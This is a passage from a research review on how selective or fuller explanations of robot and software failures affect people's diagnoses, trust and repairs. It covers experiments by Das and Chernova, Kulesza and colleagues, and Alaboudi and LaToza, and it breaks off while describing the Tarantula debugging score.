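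The second experiment, with 143 people, reversed the task. Participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer whether the outcome had needed both. In this group, 87% chose the abnormal cause when both were necessary and 33% when one was enough. If the two arrangements are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that both were necessary after Ben names the abnormal cause:

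0.87 × 0.5 / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

Participants' average answer was 74 out of 100, compared with 27 when Ben named the normal cause. People can therefore learn how a system works from which cause someone chooses to name. An owner needs this kind of knowledge to decide on a repair or predict the next failure.

A badly chosen cause can also mislead people. Konuk and colleagues similarly argue that naming three events in an explanation may wrongly suggest that the outcome depends strongly on all three occurring together.

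Harding and colleagues give an example of how this could lead to a bad decision. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before, so he asks Alice why Charlie is cross to find out what to apologise for. If she answers "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday is not the problem, since she would have mentioned it if it were.

Suppose Charlie is upset only about Bob's lateness, but Alice tells Bob that the forgotten birthday is also a cause. Bob did forget it, so he has no reason to doubt her. He apologises for both and reminds Charlie of something Charlie was not upset about. Harding and colleagues assign Bob a pay-off of 1 for the right apology and −1 for this one.

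The same model shows when an explanation should include a second cause. If two roommates drank Bob's milk and Alice names only one, Bob may confront only that roommate and keep losing milk. Naming both is better, unless the longer answer takes more effort than it is worth.

The argument is weakest where it applies evidence about naming one cause to explanations that list several. Participants in Kirfel and colleagues' experiments heard Ben name one of two genuine causes, and the experiments did not test what people infer when a speaker adds a factor that did nothing. Whether listeners form the false belief also depends on how much they have to take on trust. Someone who can see that a lamp could not have blocked the robot's arm may find the explanation clumsy rather than blame the lamp.

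### Whether people read a machine's list in the same way

The argument also assumes that the speaker chose which causes to mention. Harding and colleagues' model describes a speaker who knows exactly what happened and wants only to help. Das and Chernova's simplest software includes the lamp in its sentence whether or not it matters. A reader who knew this would have no reason to infer anything from the mention of the lamp.

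Kirfel and colleagues expect listeners to take a speaker's habits into account when they know them. For example, if a listener knows that a speaker always names the abnormal cause, hearing it named does not show whether the outcome needed both causes. In their experiments, however, participants knew nothing about the habits of the speaker, Ben, and their inferences were in line with what they would have said in his place. In the second experiment, people whose own choice depended on whether both causes were necessary drew the strongest conclusions from Ben's choice. Their average answers differed by 59 points depending on which cause he named, compared with about 31 points for people who always chose the same kind of cause.

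A robot's owner is often in a similar position, reading a sentence that contains the word "because" without knowing how the software produced it. The owner may then interpret the sentence as if a person had said it, and infer that the lamp is important. This is an extrapolation, since Ben was presented as another participant, not a machine. Owners might instead expect software to name causes indiscriminately, particularly after they have read a few of its explanations and noticed that all of them mention the desk.

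If people read a machine's list as they would a person's, a true but irrelevant fact does harm whenever it follows "because", and the software should leave it out. If they mainly need to know how the software compiled the list, a note saying that the list includes everything near the card could prevent much of the harm. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving everyone the same five facts and telling one group that a person chose them, a second that a robot chose them, and a third that the robot lists whatever is nearby.

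## Robot-failure experiments that compare selected causes with fuller lists

Das and Chernova's experiment comes closest to directly testing whether extraneous causes hinder people judging a robot's failure. Some participants read every recorded fact about where an object was, while others read only the facts the software had picked out as explaining the failure. Other robot studies test this less directly because they changed the kind of information people received rather than the number of surplus causes.

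### From a scene graph to an explanation

Das and Chernova's software builds its scene graph with a neural network, which labels how the objects in the robot's camera view are related. The network records each relation as a triple, such as (credit card, underneath, newspaper), and can also give each object one attribute, such as "fragile". The researchers trained and tested the network on 188 simulated images of cluttered countertops, tables and desks. It labelled 84.9% of relations correctly, and in many of its errors it confused labels with similar meanings, such as "close to" and "near". The researchers supplied the objects' names and positions, so the network did not have to recognise them.

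The full list gives every triple that involves the target object, because the graph doesn't show which relation stopped the robot. The shorter version adds pairwise ranking, in which a set of classifiers compares the facts two at a time to determine whether one explains the failure better or both explain it equally well. A fact gains a point for each win or tie. The explanation then includes the fact with the most points, or all the facts that share the top score.

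Take the five facts about the credit card, and suppose that every comparison comes out right. The newspaper beats the other four facts and scores 4. The desk, lamp, mug and laptop each lose to the newspaper but tie with one another, so they score 3 each. The software therefore names only the newspaper. If two of the five facts were true causes, each would beat the three irrelevant facts and tie with the other cause, so both would score 4. The irrelevant facts would score 2, and the software would name both causes. (The real software counts votes from three classifiers for each comparison, but the principle is the same.)

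The newspaper has the highest score by only one point, so a single error can change the explanation. If the classifiers judged that the lamp explained the failure as well as the newspaper did, the lamp would also score 4 and the explanation would include it again. If two true causes were tied but the classifiers ranked one higher, the explanation would omit the other.

The classifiers learn from labels that the researchers assigned using their own knowledge of each failure. Their only inputs are the relation between two objects and the objects' attributes. The software does not run a counterfactual test, which would mean moving the newspaper and sending the robot for the card again. The ranking therefore reproduces, with some errors, what the researchers thought had caused each failure.

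### What the participants read and how they did

In a preliminary study, Das and Chernova asked people which of three descriptions best helped them understand a failure. The first gave no explanation. The second was a "context-based" explanation of the kind their earlier software produced, such as "credit card is occluded" (hidden from view). The third, which the researchers wrote by hand, named the objects involved, such as the newspaper on top of the card. People found the third most useful for every type of failure. "Occluded" and "underneath a newspaper" both give a single correct cause, so people preferred more detail about that cause, and the result has no bearing on how many causes to name.

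For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 93 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded three who made no mistakes before receiving any explanations, which left 15 people in each of six groups. One group read no explanations, and another read context-based ones. The other four read explanations from scene graphs, either as full lists or as ranked selections. For each format, one group's explanations used the correct ("ground truth") relations, and the other's used the relations the network predicted.

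Everyone first judged 16 failures without help, then 16 new ones with their group's type of explanation. For each failure, they saw images of the scene and selected the causes and remedies from a set of options. The researchers measured how much each person improved between the two stages. Some failures had a single spatial cause, such as the newspaper. Compound failures had several spatial causes, and attribute failures came from a property of the object, such as a vase being fragile.

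Across all the failures, people who read ranked explanations improved more at identifying causes than people who read full lists, context-based explanations or no explanation (p < 0.001 for each comparison). This was true whether the ranked explanations used predicted or correct relations. The results were similar for single spatial failures and attribute failures considered separately.

People who read the full lists improved more on attribute failures than people who read nothing (p < 0.05), but less than people who read ranked explanations (p < 0.001). Das and Chernova report no such advantage over reading nothing for the other types of failure. One possible reason is that a picture can show a newspaper lying on a card but not that a vase is too fragile to grip. The word "fragile" may also be easy to pick out from a list of locations.

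Context-based explanations made people worse at identifying the causes of attribute failures. The older software could name only a limited set of single spatial causes, so it could not give the true cause of these failures. The harm therefore came from leaving out the true cause, possibly while naming a false one, so this result offers little evidence about explanations that give the true cause plus an extra one.

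For compound failures, only the ranked explanations with correct relations led to a significant improvement. Das and Chernova think the network needs to get better at detecting several causes in one scene. Ranking errors could also have contributed, since ranking one of two tied causes above the other removes a true cause. Shortening an explanation can therefore do harm if the software can't reliably identify which causes to keep.

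The results for choosing remedies were broadly similar, and ranked explanations again did best overall. For single spatial failures, however, only ranked explanations with correct relations significantly improved people's choices. Those with predicted relations had helped people identify the causes of these failures but did not significantly help them choose remedies.

One sentence in the paper conflicts with these results. It lists the ranked and the full explanations with correct relations as the two that most helped people identify causes. But in the significance tests, the ranked explanations with predicted relations did clearly better than the full lists with correct relations. The paper's conclusion also credits the ranked explanations, so the sentence probably names the wrong condition.

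### Precision or length

The ranked explanations were shorter than the full lists and contained fewer extraneous causes. Some people may have done worse with the full lists because they mistook irrelevant facts for causes, and others because they did not read long sentences carefully. The whole task covered 32 failures and took 20 to 30 minutes on average, or less than a minute per failure.

Separate evidence indicates that length matters. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 100-person study by Narayanan and colleagues in which larger explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. If length alone caused the difference in Das and Chernova's experiment, cutting any words would have helped, even words that made no claim about causes.

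An experiment could separate the effect of length from the effect of false causal claims by moving the surplus facts out of the "because" clause. One group would read that the robot could not pick up the card because it was underneath a newspaper. Another would read all five facts after "because". A third would read that the newspaper was the cause, and then a separate sentence giving the other four facts about where the card was. The two longer explanations would give the same facts in nearly the same number of words. If people did equally badly with both, length would be the likely problem. If they did badly only when all five facts followed "because", the false causal claims would be the likely problem.

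Das and Chernova's test also favors the ranked explanations because the version with correct relations nearly states the answer. Someone who reads that the card is underneath a newspaper can choose the matching option without thinking about how the robot works. A high score therefore does not show that the person could predict the robot's next failure, and the study did not test this.

The full list with correct relations also contained the answer, but its readers still did significantly worse. They also had images of the scene, so they could have checked which objects were in the way. This is evidence that people will not easily spot the newspaper and ignore the lamp. The extra facts seem to have removed much of the benefit of naming the true cause, but not to have left people worse off than with no explanation, since Das and Chernova do not report any such difference. With only 15 people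 in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

Compound failures were scored on recall alone, so readers were not penalised for selecting every cause on a list. This should have favoured the full lists, but neither helped significantly, which suggests that their readers still missed true causes. The evidence is weak because every group, including the one with no explanations, improved strongly on compound failures. Das and Chernova think the causes may have been easier to see in the later scenes, which would have left less room for any explanation to help.

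### When adding information helps

Das, Banerjee and Chernova found in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* that a longer explanation can be better than a shorter one. Their participants watched a simulated robot try to carry objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. When something hid the object, one group read the shortest explanation, that the robot could not find it. A second group also read the reason, "because the object is hidden from view", which the researchers called context. Two more groups read versions of these explanations that began with the last action the robot had completed, such as scanning the objects at its current location. A fifth group read no explanations.

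The researchers recruited 80 people and excluded 10 who made no mistakes before receiving explanations, leaving 13 to 15 in each group. Participants judged six failures without help and then 12 with explanations. Each failure had one cause. Unlike in Das and Chernova's experiment, participants learned their score after judging each failure, which gave them a chance to learn from their mistakes.

Explanations with context improved people's identification of causes more than explanations without it (p = 0.014) or no explanation (p = 0.001). They also led to better choices of remedy than no explanation (p = 0.007). The context included the true cause, which the shortest explanation omitted, so here the longer explanation had higher recall. These results make it less likely that brevity alone explains the success of Das and Chernova's ranked explanations.

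The robot's last completed action, a scan, did not cause the failure, yet people who read about it identified causes and remedies better than people who read no explanation. The researchers suggest that mentioning the scan showed how far the robot had got. Someone who knows that the robot finished scanning can rule out earlier problems, such as a failure to reach the table. But about half the people in this comparison had also read the true cause, so it does not isolate the effect of mentioning the scan.

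The explanations that included both the last action and the context scored highest overall, so the extra fact did no obvious harm. One reason may be its position in the sentence. The robot had finished scanning "but" could not find the object, and the true cause came after "because", so readers had no reason to blame the scan. In Das and Chernova's full lists, by contrast, every surplus fact followed "because".

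Das, Banerjee and Chernova assumed that explanations could be any length and left the trade-off between detail and brevity to later research. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) used their categories to design three levels of spoken explanation for a robot. The levels add the cause and then the previous action, so they also vary useful detail rather than the number of extraneous causes.

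### Selective explanations of plans for several robots

In *CE-MRS*, Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied people who check plans for a team of robots. Their software answers questions such as "Why is the ambulance not assigned to clear this debris?" by building the alternative plan the question implies and comparing it with the original.

To find how the alternative differs, the software compares 12 figures: the total time, the time for each of the study's seven tasks and the time for each of its four robots. It reports a change in time only if the change exceeds a threshold of 10%. It applies no threshold to changes in which robot does which task. The researchers chose the 10% threshold by running simulated questions with different values, not by testing which value helped people most.

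In the experiment, 22 people each reviewed six plans for emergency rescues. Two plans came from correct data, and each of the other four came from data with five planted errors in the robots' abilities or speeds, or in the requirements of the tasks. Half the participants used CE-MRS and half used an older method called CMAoE, which presents its comparisons in a table. People using CE-MRS corrected 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for people using CMAoE, and made fewer unnecessary changes (an average of 1.33, compared with 5.24).

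The tables were not fuller lists of causes, so this is not strong evidence that selecting the main causes helps. If the alternative plan was impossible, CMAoE showed only that there was an error and the plan could not run. CE-MRS showed the robots' recorded abilities and the task's requirements, so an operator might notice, for example, that the data wrongly listed a forklift for the ambulance. In the researchers' example of a speed error, the CE-MRS explanation was seven lines long and included both robots' speeds, while the table gave only the minutes gained or lost.

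The selective explanations therefore often contained more information than the tables, and in a different format. Their advantage probably came mostly from including relevant facts that the tables omitted. CE-MRS was significantly better for errors in abilities and requirements, which the tables did not show, but not for speed errors, where the tables showed the effects on timing.

With either kind of explanation, people were poor at judging whether they had fixed everything. After making their corrections, those with CE-MRS were right 18% of the time and those with the tables 23%. People left at least one error in 75% of the faulty plans they checked with CE-MRS and in all of those they checked with the tables. So an explanation can help someone repair a system without helping them decide whether it is ready to use.

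### True causes that look irrelevant

Selecting causes also requires knowing which factors affect the machine's behavior, and these may not be the ones people consider important. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of a program that learned by trial and error to make coffee in a simple video game. The recipes were fictional and could include lava, so participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers trained the program in an unchanging environment so that it would handle changes poorly, then altered one thing in each of four scenarios to make it fail or work inefficiently.

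All 70 participants watched a video of each scenario and saw four snapshots from it. With each snapshot, 37 participants also saw a generated image of the scene that the program would have needed to see to act correctly. Participants then identified what had gone wrong by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it. A random guess had a one in 16 chance of being right.

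| Change to the scene | Correct with expected scenes | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The removal of a non-essential object was by far the hardest change to identify. Ten of the 37 people who saw the expected scenes identified it, compared with one of the 33 who didn't see them. The recipe did not call for the object, but the program had come to depend on it, so its absence did cause the problem. Most people seem to have looked for a cause that made sense given the recipe.

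This is a problem for software that uses human judgement to decide which causes are extraneous. Das and Chernova's ranking learns from labels assigned by researchers, which is reasonable when a newspaper is covering a card. But if people labelled the causes of the coffee-making failures the same way, they might mark the missing non-essential object as irrelevant, and the software would then produce a shorter explanation that left out the true cause.

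Singh and colleagues compared people who had an explanation with people who did not, but did not vary the number of causes. Each expected scene showed the surroundings as a whole rather than a selected cause, so participants had to find the important difference themselves. Only one of the four snapshots came from the moment when the program went wrong, and the researchers chose the other three at random. People did fairly well despite some surplus material, but no group saw only the decisive snapshot, so the study cannot show whether the other three hindered them.

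### Recent tests of surplus information

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added extraneous causes to an explanation of a machine failure while keeping all the true ones, which would vary the explanation's precision but not its recall. Recent robot studies have varied other factors. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) compares listeners who know different amounts about the robot and its surroundings. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares explanations of what a robot has failed to learn with just watching it act.

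*HEXAR* (2026), a system for explaining robots, provides evidence that surplus information can make an explanation worse. It compares explanations from one selected part of a robot's software, such as its planner or navigation system, with explanations that draw on every part. The selective explanations were accurate in 93% of cases, compared with 67% for the others. Three of the researchers scored them without knowing which method had produced each one. The researchers did not test whether the explanations helped users.

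*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used a method that could be adapted to the missing experiment. Its participants saw explanations of which features an AI system had used, at four levels of correctness, and then predicted the system's decisions. Even fully correct explanations did not guarantee accurate predictions. The researchers suggest varying sparsity, or how few features an explanation includes, in the same way. An experiment on how people judge failures would also need a system that makes mistakes, because the simulated AI in this study always decided correctly.

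The nearest recent comparison is *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, in which Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a kitchen robot's surprising actions. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but the robot first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Participants rated the usefulness of six explanations for each action from 1 to 5.

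Explanations that gave only the key factors behind the action received an average rating of 4.38. Adding one redundant action lowered the average to 4.06, and explanations that listed many of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88. Explanations that gave only the robot's general goal averaged 1.59. The redundant action therefore lowered ratings by about 0.3 points, compared with 2.8 points for replacing the key factors with a goal. Wang and colleagues did not report whether the 0.3-point difference was statistically significant. The added item was another action by the robot, not a supposed cause, and participants rated the explanations without having to diagnose or repair anything.

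## Whether people need a complete account of the system

Naming the newspaper explains why the robot could not pick up one credit card, but the owner learns little about how the robot finds and grasps things. Some researchers argue that people need this wider account to understand a machine, even if much of it is irrelevant to the particular failure. Their main evidence is a small study of a music recommender. Larger experiments have since measured the drawbacks of longer, more detailed explanations for readers.

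### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed two terms from formal logic to describe explanations of software. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation describes. An explanation is less sound if it presents a few simple rules when the program adds up the weights of many features. It is less complete if it includes only some of the factors the program uses.

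Soundness and completeness resemble precision and recall, but they apply to an account of the whole system rather than to the causes of a single failure. "The robot could not pick up the card because a newspaper was covering it" has a precision and a recall of 1. It is still far from complete because it leaves out the camera, the grasp-planning software and nearly everything else about the robot. An accurate manual covering all of this would be sound and complete without naming the cause of this failure, and an owner who only wanted the card would not need most of it.

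So even if people benefit from a complete account of a system, they may not benefit from a longer list of causes for each failure. Miller blurs this difference in his survey by summarising the study as if completeness meant identifying all the underlying causes, which makes the study sound like a direct test of recall. He also writes that the researchers trained the recommender to give less correct recommendations, but they simplified only the explanations.

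### The music recommender study

Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender and tried it on 17 people with no background in computer science. Each person named five artists. The software searched data on about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched that list, then picked 20 more artists those users often played. It used 100 decision trees, which are branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, to choose songs by those artists. Each tree predicted whether the person would like a song, and the software recommended the songs with the most yes predictions, up to eight per person.

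Participants could consult paper sheets about the recommendations while they listened. To vary soundness, the researchers changed the sheet that explained why the software had chosen a song. The soundest version showed a sample of the real trees, the middle version showed one tree that imitated them, and the least sound version showed a single feature. To vary completeness, they changed how many of the 15 similar listeners the sheets included and whether participants also saw the software's confidence in each choice and a flow chart of the whole process.

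| Soundness | Completeness | Reasons for the song | Similar listeners | Confidence | Flow chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One imitation tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High | Low | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low | High | One feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Everyone also received a full list of the song features that the software could use.

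After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the software had recommended it. The researchers scored each person's mental model by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness, although nobody scored above 8.4. The group whose explanations were low in soundness but high in completeness had the second-best average, and the other two groups did worst.

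People in the two high-completeness groups averaged 5.5 mentions of valid song features, compared with 4.3 for everyone else. They averaged 4.6 mentions of invalid features, which the recommender did not use, compared with 6.3 for everyone else. The researchers counted each kind of mention at most once per song, so these averages reflect how often people mentioned such features more than how many different ones they knew.

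The three lowest trust ratings came from the group whose explanations had low soundness and high completeness. One member of this group could not understand why the sheets kept listing only loudness. Yet the same group was the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort.

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but their study is too small and too unevenly designed to establish this. Each group had only four or five people, so one or two talkative participants could account for a difference of one or two mentions. There was no group with low soundness and low completeness, so each quality can be isolated in only one comparison, between two groups with eight people in total. Of the two high-soundness groups, the one with fuller explanations did better, and of the two high-completeness groups, the one with sounder explanations did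 better, so on this evidence both completeness and soundness helped.

The researchers also suggest that complex explanations can draw attention away from other explanations. People in the high-soundness groups looked at the flow chart an average of 0.8 times, compared with 1.4 times in the low-soundness group. However, one of the two high-soundness groups never received the flow chart. If the average includes that group, it is weak evidence of what people chose to look at.

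Some additions also helped more than others. Only two participants mentioned the software's confidence, once each. Participants rarely referred to the flow chart either, but half of those who did correctly described how the software chose artists.

The study also cannot show whether fuller explanations led people to blame the wrong features for particular songs, because the researchers counted a feature as valid if the recommender used it at all, whether or not it had influenced the song in question. Suppose the software recommended an unwanted song because of its loudness, and a participant blamed the tempo. The answer would count as valid if the recommender used tempo for other songs, even though tempo was extraneous to that recommendation. The study also didn't measure whether participants could correct the recommender or predict its next choice.

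A qualitative study of this size can still reveal what kinds of mistakes people make and show that an expected problem is not inevitable. The researchers had expected the fullest and soundest explanations to overload people, but at least a few participants coped with them well. However, the study cannot reliably estimate how much completeness helps.

### A larger test of soundness

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this design, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested soundness on its own with 200 people. Participants looked at a jagged line and predicted whether an AI system would label it A or B. The label depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Other stretches had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured overlay, to find the stretch that mattered.

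The researchers shifted the overlay so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch. Each participant saw only one version, practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

| Share of the right stretch covered | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

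Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so an explanation that was 70% correct was almost useless. The comparison between explanations that were 85% and 100% correct was inconclusive. Even with fully correct overlays, only 14 of 51 people could describe the pattern that determined the AI's answers.

These results are evidence against treating soundness as secondary, but they concern a different kind of unsoundness. Kulesza and colleagues' least sound sheet reduced a complicated process to one real feature, while the shifted overlay directed people partly to the wrong place and left some of the right place uncovered. Precision and recall therefore fell together, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra area or the missing area caused the harm.

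### The argument from gap-filling

The recommender study's scores are one reason to favor fuller explanations. Another is an argument with three premises: people fill the gaps in an incomplete explanation with causes they invent, invented causes do more harm than accurate but unneeded information, and telling people more leaves them fewer gaps to fill. If all three are true, an explainer who is unsure what to include should say more.

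Good evidence supports the premise that people fill gaps. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, nine people studied a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The researchers showed them three explanations, one at a time, and asked four questions about each. No single explanation could answer all four, but participants rarely concluded that information was missing. One explanation gave the smallest set of feature changes that would raise an applicant's score to a target. Seven of the nine assumed that these features had mattered most to the original score, although the explanation did not show this.

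In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency among 200 people who saw one of two simple models explained in four ways. People most readily drew unsupported conclusions from the explanations they understood best. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised what the explanation left out. These studies show that people go beyond what an explanation supports, though the causes they infer may be true.

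People also invent causes when the explanation is complete. All 17 participants in the recommender study had the full list of features, yet each assumed at some point that the software used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One participant, who had read the list several times, asked whether the computer took lyrics into account, then read it again and decided that it probably didn't. Participants may have been thinking about what makes a song appeal to a person, and a list of the software's inputs does not necessarily change that.

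The premise that invented causes are worse than unneeded information is harder to test, because none of these studies compared the two. The premise is plausible for general facts about a system. Someone who wrongly thinks a music recommender analyzes the singer's voice may waste time trying to correct it on that basis, whereas learning that it uses tempo could be useful later, even if tempo didn't affect today's unwanted song. The premise is less plausible when the extra information is presented as a cause of a particular failure. An owner who reads that the lamp stopped the robot has more reason to blame the lamp than one who only wonders whether it did. In Das and Chernova's experiment, people given full lists of facts did worse than people given ranked selections.

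The evidence is mixed on whether telling people more stops them from inventing causes. In the recommender study, people with high-completeness explanations mentioned invalid features less often, but still did so 4.6 times on average. The credit-card interviews tested this more directly. After participants had seen the three explanations separately, the researchers showed them all three together, which gave them the answer to every question. Many participants stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive, and either used the others to confirm what they already thought or ignored them when they seemed to conflict with it. A chatbot that answered their questions with further explanations did not reliably correct their misunderstandings either.

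The researchers then designed a chatbot that warns people when an explanation cannot answer their question, tells them why, and offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Because it combines a warning with extra information, the study does not show that the warning alone caused the improvement. But in the earlier interviews, extra information without a warning had often failed to help.

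The argument therefore does not show that explanations should be complete. An explainer can also deal with a gap by saying what the explanation leaves out or what the system does not use. "The recommender does not analyse lyrics or the singer's voice" addresses the mistake directly and is much shorter than a full account of the recommender. For the credit card, the equivalent would be "Only the newspaper was in the way".

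### Experiments on the size of an explanation

A more complete explanation is usually longer. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how much harder the extra length makes an explanation to use. They ran six experiments with 100 people each. Participants checked whether a recommended meal or medicine for a fictional alien agreed with a list of rules. The rules linked conditions, such as the weather or a symptom, to types of food or medicine. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge of diets or drugs.

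In the two experiments on length, the lists had two, six or ten lines. Each extra line added an average of 3.8 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly about meals, and 3.3 seconds for medicines. At that rate, going from two lines to ten adds 26 to 30 seconds. People also rated longer explanations as worse. Length had much less effect on accuracy, although longer lists significantly reduced it in the medicine experiment.

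*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a follow-up with 900 recruits in which that reduction did not recur. Besides checking recommendations, participants now had to choose suitable ones themselves and judge whether changing one condition would change the answer. They took about 10 seconds longer with longer lists, and about 20 seconds longer when explanations introduced new concepts that they had to work out before applying the other rules. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants made more errors on questions about changing a condition, the closest of the three tasks to choosing a repair, than on questions about choosing a recommendation.

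These experiments suggest that careful readers can cope with a long explanation if they take the time. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and excluded people who failed the practice questions. The follow-up analysis included fewer than half of the recruits. Someone using a robot may read its explanation less carefully before trying again.

The rules also made surplus information easier to ignore than it would be in a list of causes. A rule about rainy days states when it applies, so a reader judging a sunny day can skip it. The five facts about the credit card have no such conditions, so readers have to work out for themselves that the lamp is irrelevant.

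More recent work also links detail with effort. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), people judged software that turns questions into database queries. Those who were shown the most detail about how it worked found the explanations complicated, though some also found them educational. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which examined tools for breast-cancer care, concludes that overly detailed explanations can take more effort to process.

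### Detail and noticing mistakes

People can check an alien's dinner against a rule without noticing that the rule is bad. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people catch a model's mistakes. In the first two, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting an inflated price. Using eight features instead of two had no strong effect on this, so the researchers kept only the two-feature model for their fourth experiment. The extra features did make the visible formula harder to use on ordinary apartments.

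The harm also depended on what people did before they saw the formula. In the third experiment, with 1,000 new recruits, participants first estimated the prices of all 12 apartments without the model. They then saw the model's prices alongside their own and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula corrected its mistakes about as well as those who did not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Estimating a price first may have made people study the apartment's odd layout before the formula could distract them. It also gave them a different starting point from the first two experiments, in which participants guessed the model's price before giving their own. People who understood the formula could guess its inflated price accurately, and that guess may have raised their own estimates. The guess cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth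 experiment did not ask for one and people who saw the formula without the note about unusual apartments still did worse.

The researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding a model's details until someone asks to see them. The second suggestion, which they did not test, would keep a complete account available without making everyone read it.

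## Lists of candidates to check, and the cost of missed and false causes

Another way to guard against leaving out the true cause is to list several possible causes and let the reader test them. People who debug software (find and fix its faults) work this way even without a list. They guess at a cause, look for evidence and guess again if they were wrong. Readers who test a false cause from a list lose the time it takes to rule it out, but they may make the wrong repair if that cause is presented as the explanation.

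### Offering programmers hypotheses

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) gave 20 developers three small web programs, each with one fault taken from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. The developers were taking a graduate software engineering course, and many also worked full time in industry.

The developers worked on each program in three timed stages. For the first seven minutes, they could run the program but not see its code. For the next ten, they could read the code and its documentation but not run or change anything. They then had 20 minutes to fix the fault. At every stage they wrote down what they thought the cause might be.

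Each developer worked on one program without help, one with two suspect places in the code (fault locations) and one with two written hypotheses. They received the help together with the code. In each pair, the first item was wrong and the second was right. The list of hypotheses therefore had a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1.

One program was supposed to make a hidden part of a web page visible. The first hypothesis, that the fault was in the style property that controls visibility, was wrong. The second was that the fault involved a command that fetches elements of the page. The command returns a collection, but the code treated the result as a single element. Both hypotheses came with instructions for testing them.

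Without help, the developers struggled to think of the right cause. They wrote down a median of two hypotheses per fault. After the first stage, only 3 of their 27 hypotheses were correct, and by the end 15 of 38 were. Across all conditions, developers who had the right hypothesis by the second stage were about five times as likely to fix the fault. Some of that gap may reflect general ability, although the analysis adjusted for experience and scores on a technical quiz.

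| Help offered | Faults fixed | Odds of a fix, relative to no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 | 1 |
| Two fault locations | 13 of 20 | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Two hypotheses | 16 of 20 | 6.24 (p = 0.04) |

With the hypotheses, the share of faults developers fixed rose from 55% to 80%. Alaboudi and LaToza write that the hypotheses made developers six times more likely to succeed, but six is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), adjusted for the task and the developer's background. Without the adjustment, the ratio is about 3.3. The standard error in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 35 for the adjusted ratio, so the hypotheses probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

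The fault locations had the same precision and recall as the hypotheses, but they did not significantly help. One developer was glad to focus on a few lines but still didn't know how to fix them. A hypothesis includes what might be wrong as well as where to look. Even so, in 6 of the 20 failed attempts, the developer had the right hypothesis by the second stage and still could not write a working fix.

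A false hypothesis at the top of the list evidently did not cancel out the benefit of the true one below it. How much it hindered developers is unknown, because no group received the true hypothesis alone. It probably hindered them only a little here, because each program had fewer than 50 lines and a developer could test the false hypothesis by looking at one or two of them.

False leads can waste more time in ordinary work. Alaboudi and LaToza also watched recordings of three programmers who broadcast their work online. One was building a face-detection program that would not compile. He spent about 20 minutes on wrong suggestions from Stack Overflow, such as looking for typos and switching compilers. Two viewers then suggested that he had not properly linked the program to OpenCV, the image-processing library it used. A three-word search on that idea led him to the fix.

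Alaboudi and LaToza later built Hypothesizer, a debugger that produces such suggestions itself. It gathers information about the defect, ranks the hypotheses that seem relevant and gives a step-by-step plan for testing each one (Alaboudi, 2023, *Hypothesis-Based Debuggers*). Developers fixed significantly more defects with it than with traditional debuggers and Stack Overflow. That comparison tested the ranking, the testing plans and the automatic evidence gathering together, so it cannot show how many hypotheses the list should contain.

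### Ranked lists of suspect code

Many debugging tools produce much longer lists, in which the items are lines of code. Tarantula, a well-known example, compares the tests that a program passes with the tests it fails. It gives each line a score:

suspicion = share of failing tests that run the line / (share of failing tests that run it + share of passing tests that run it)

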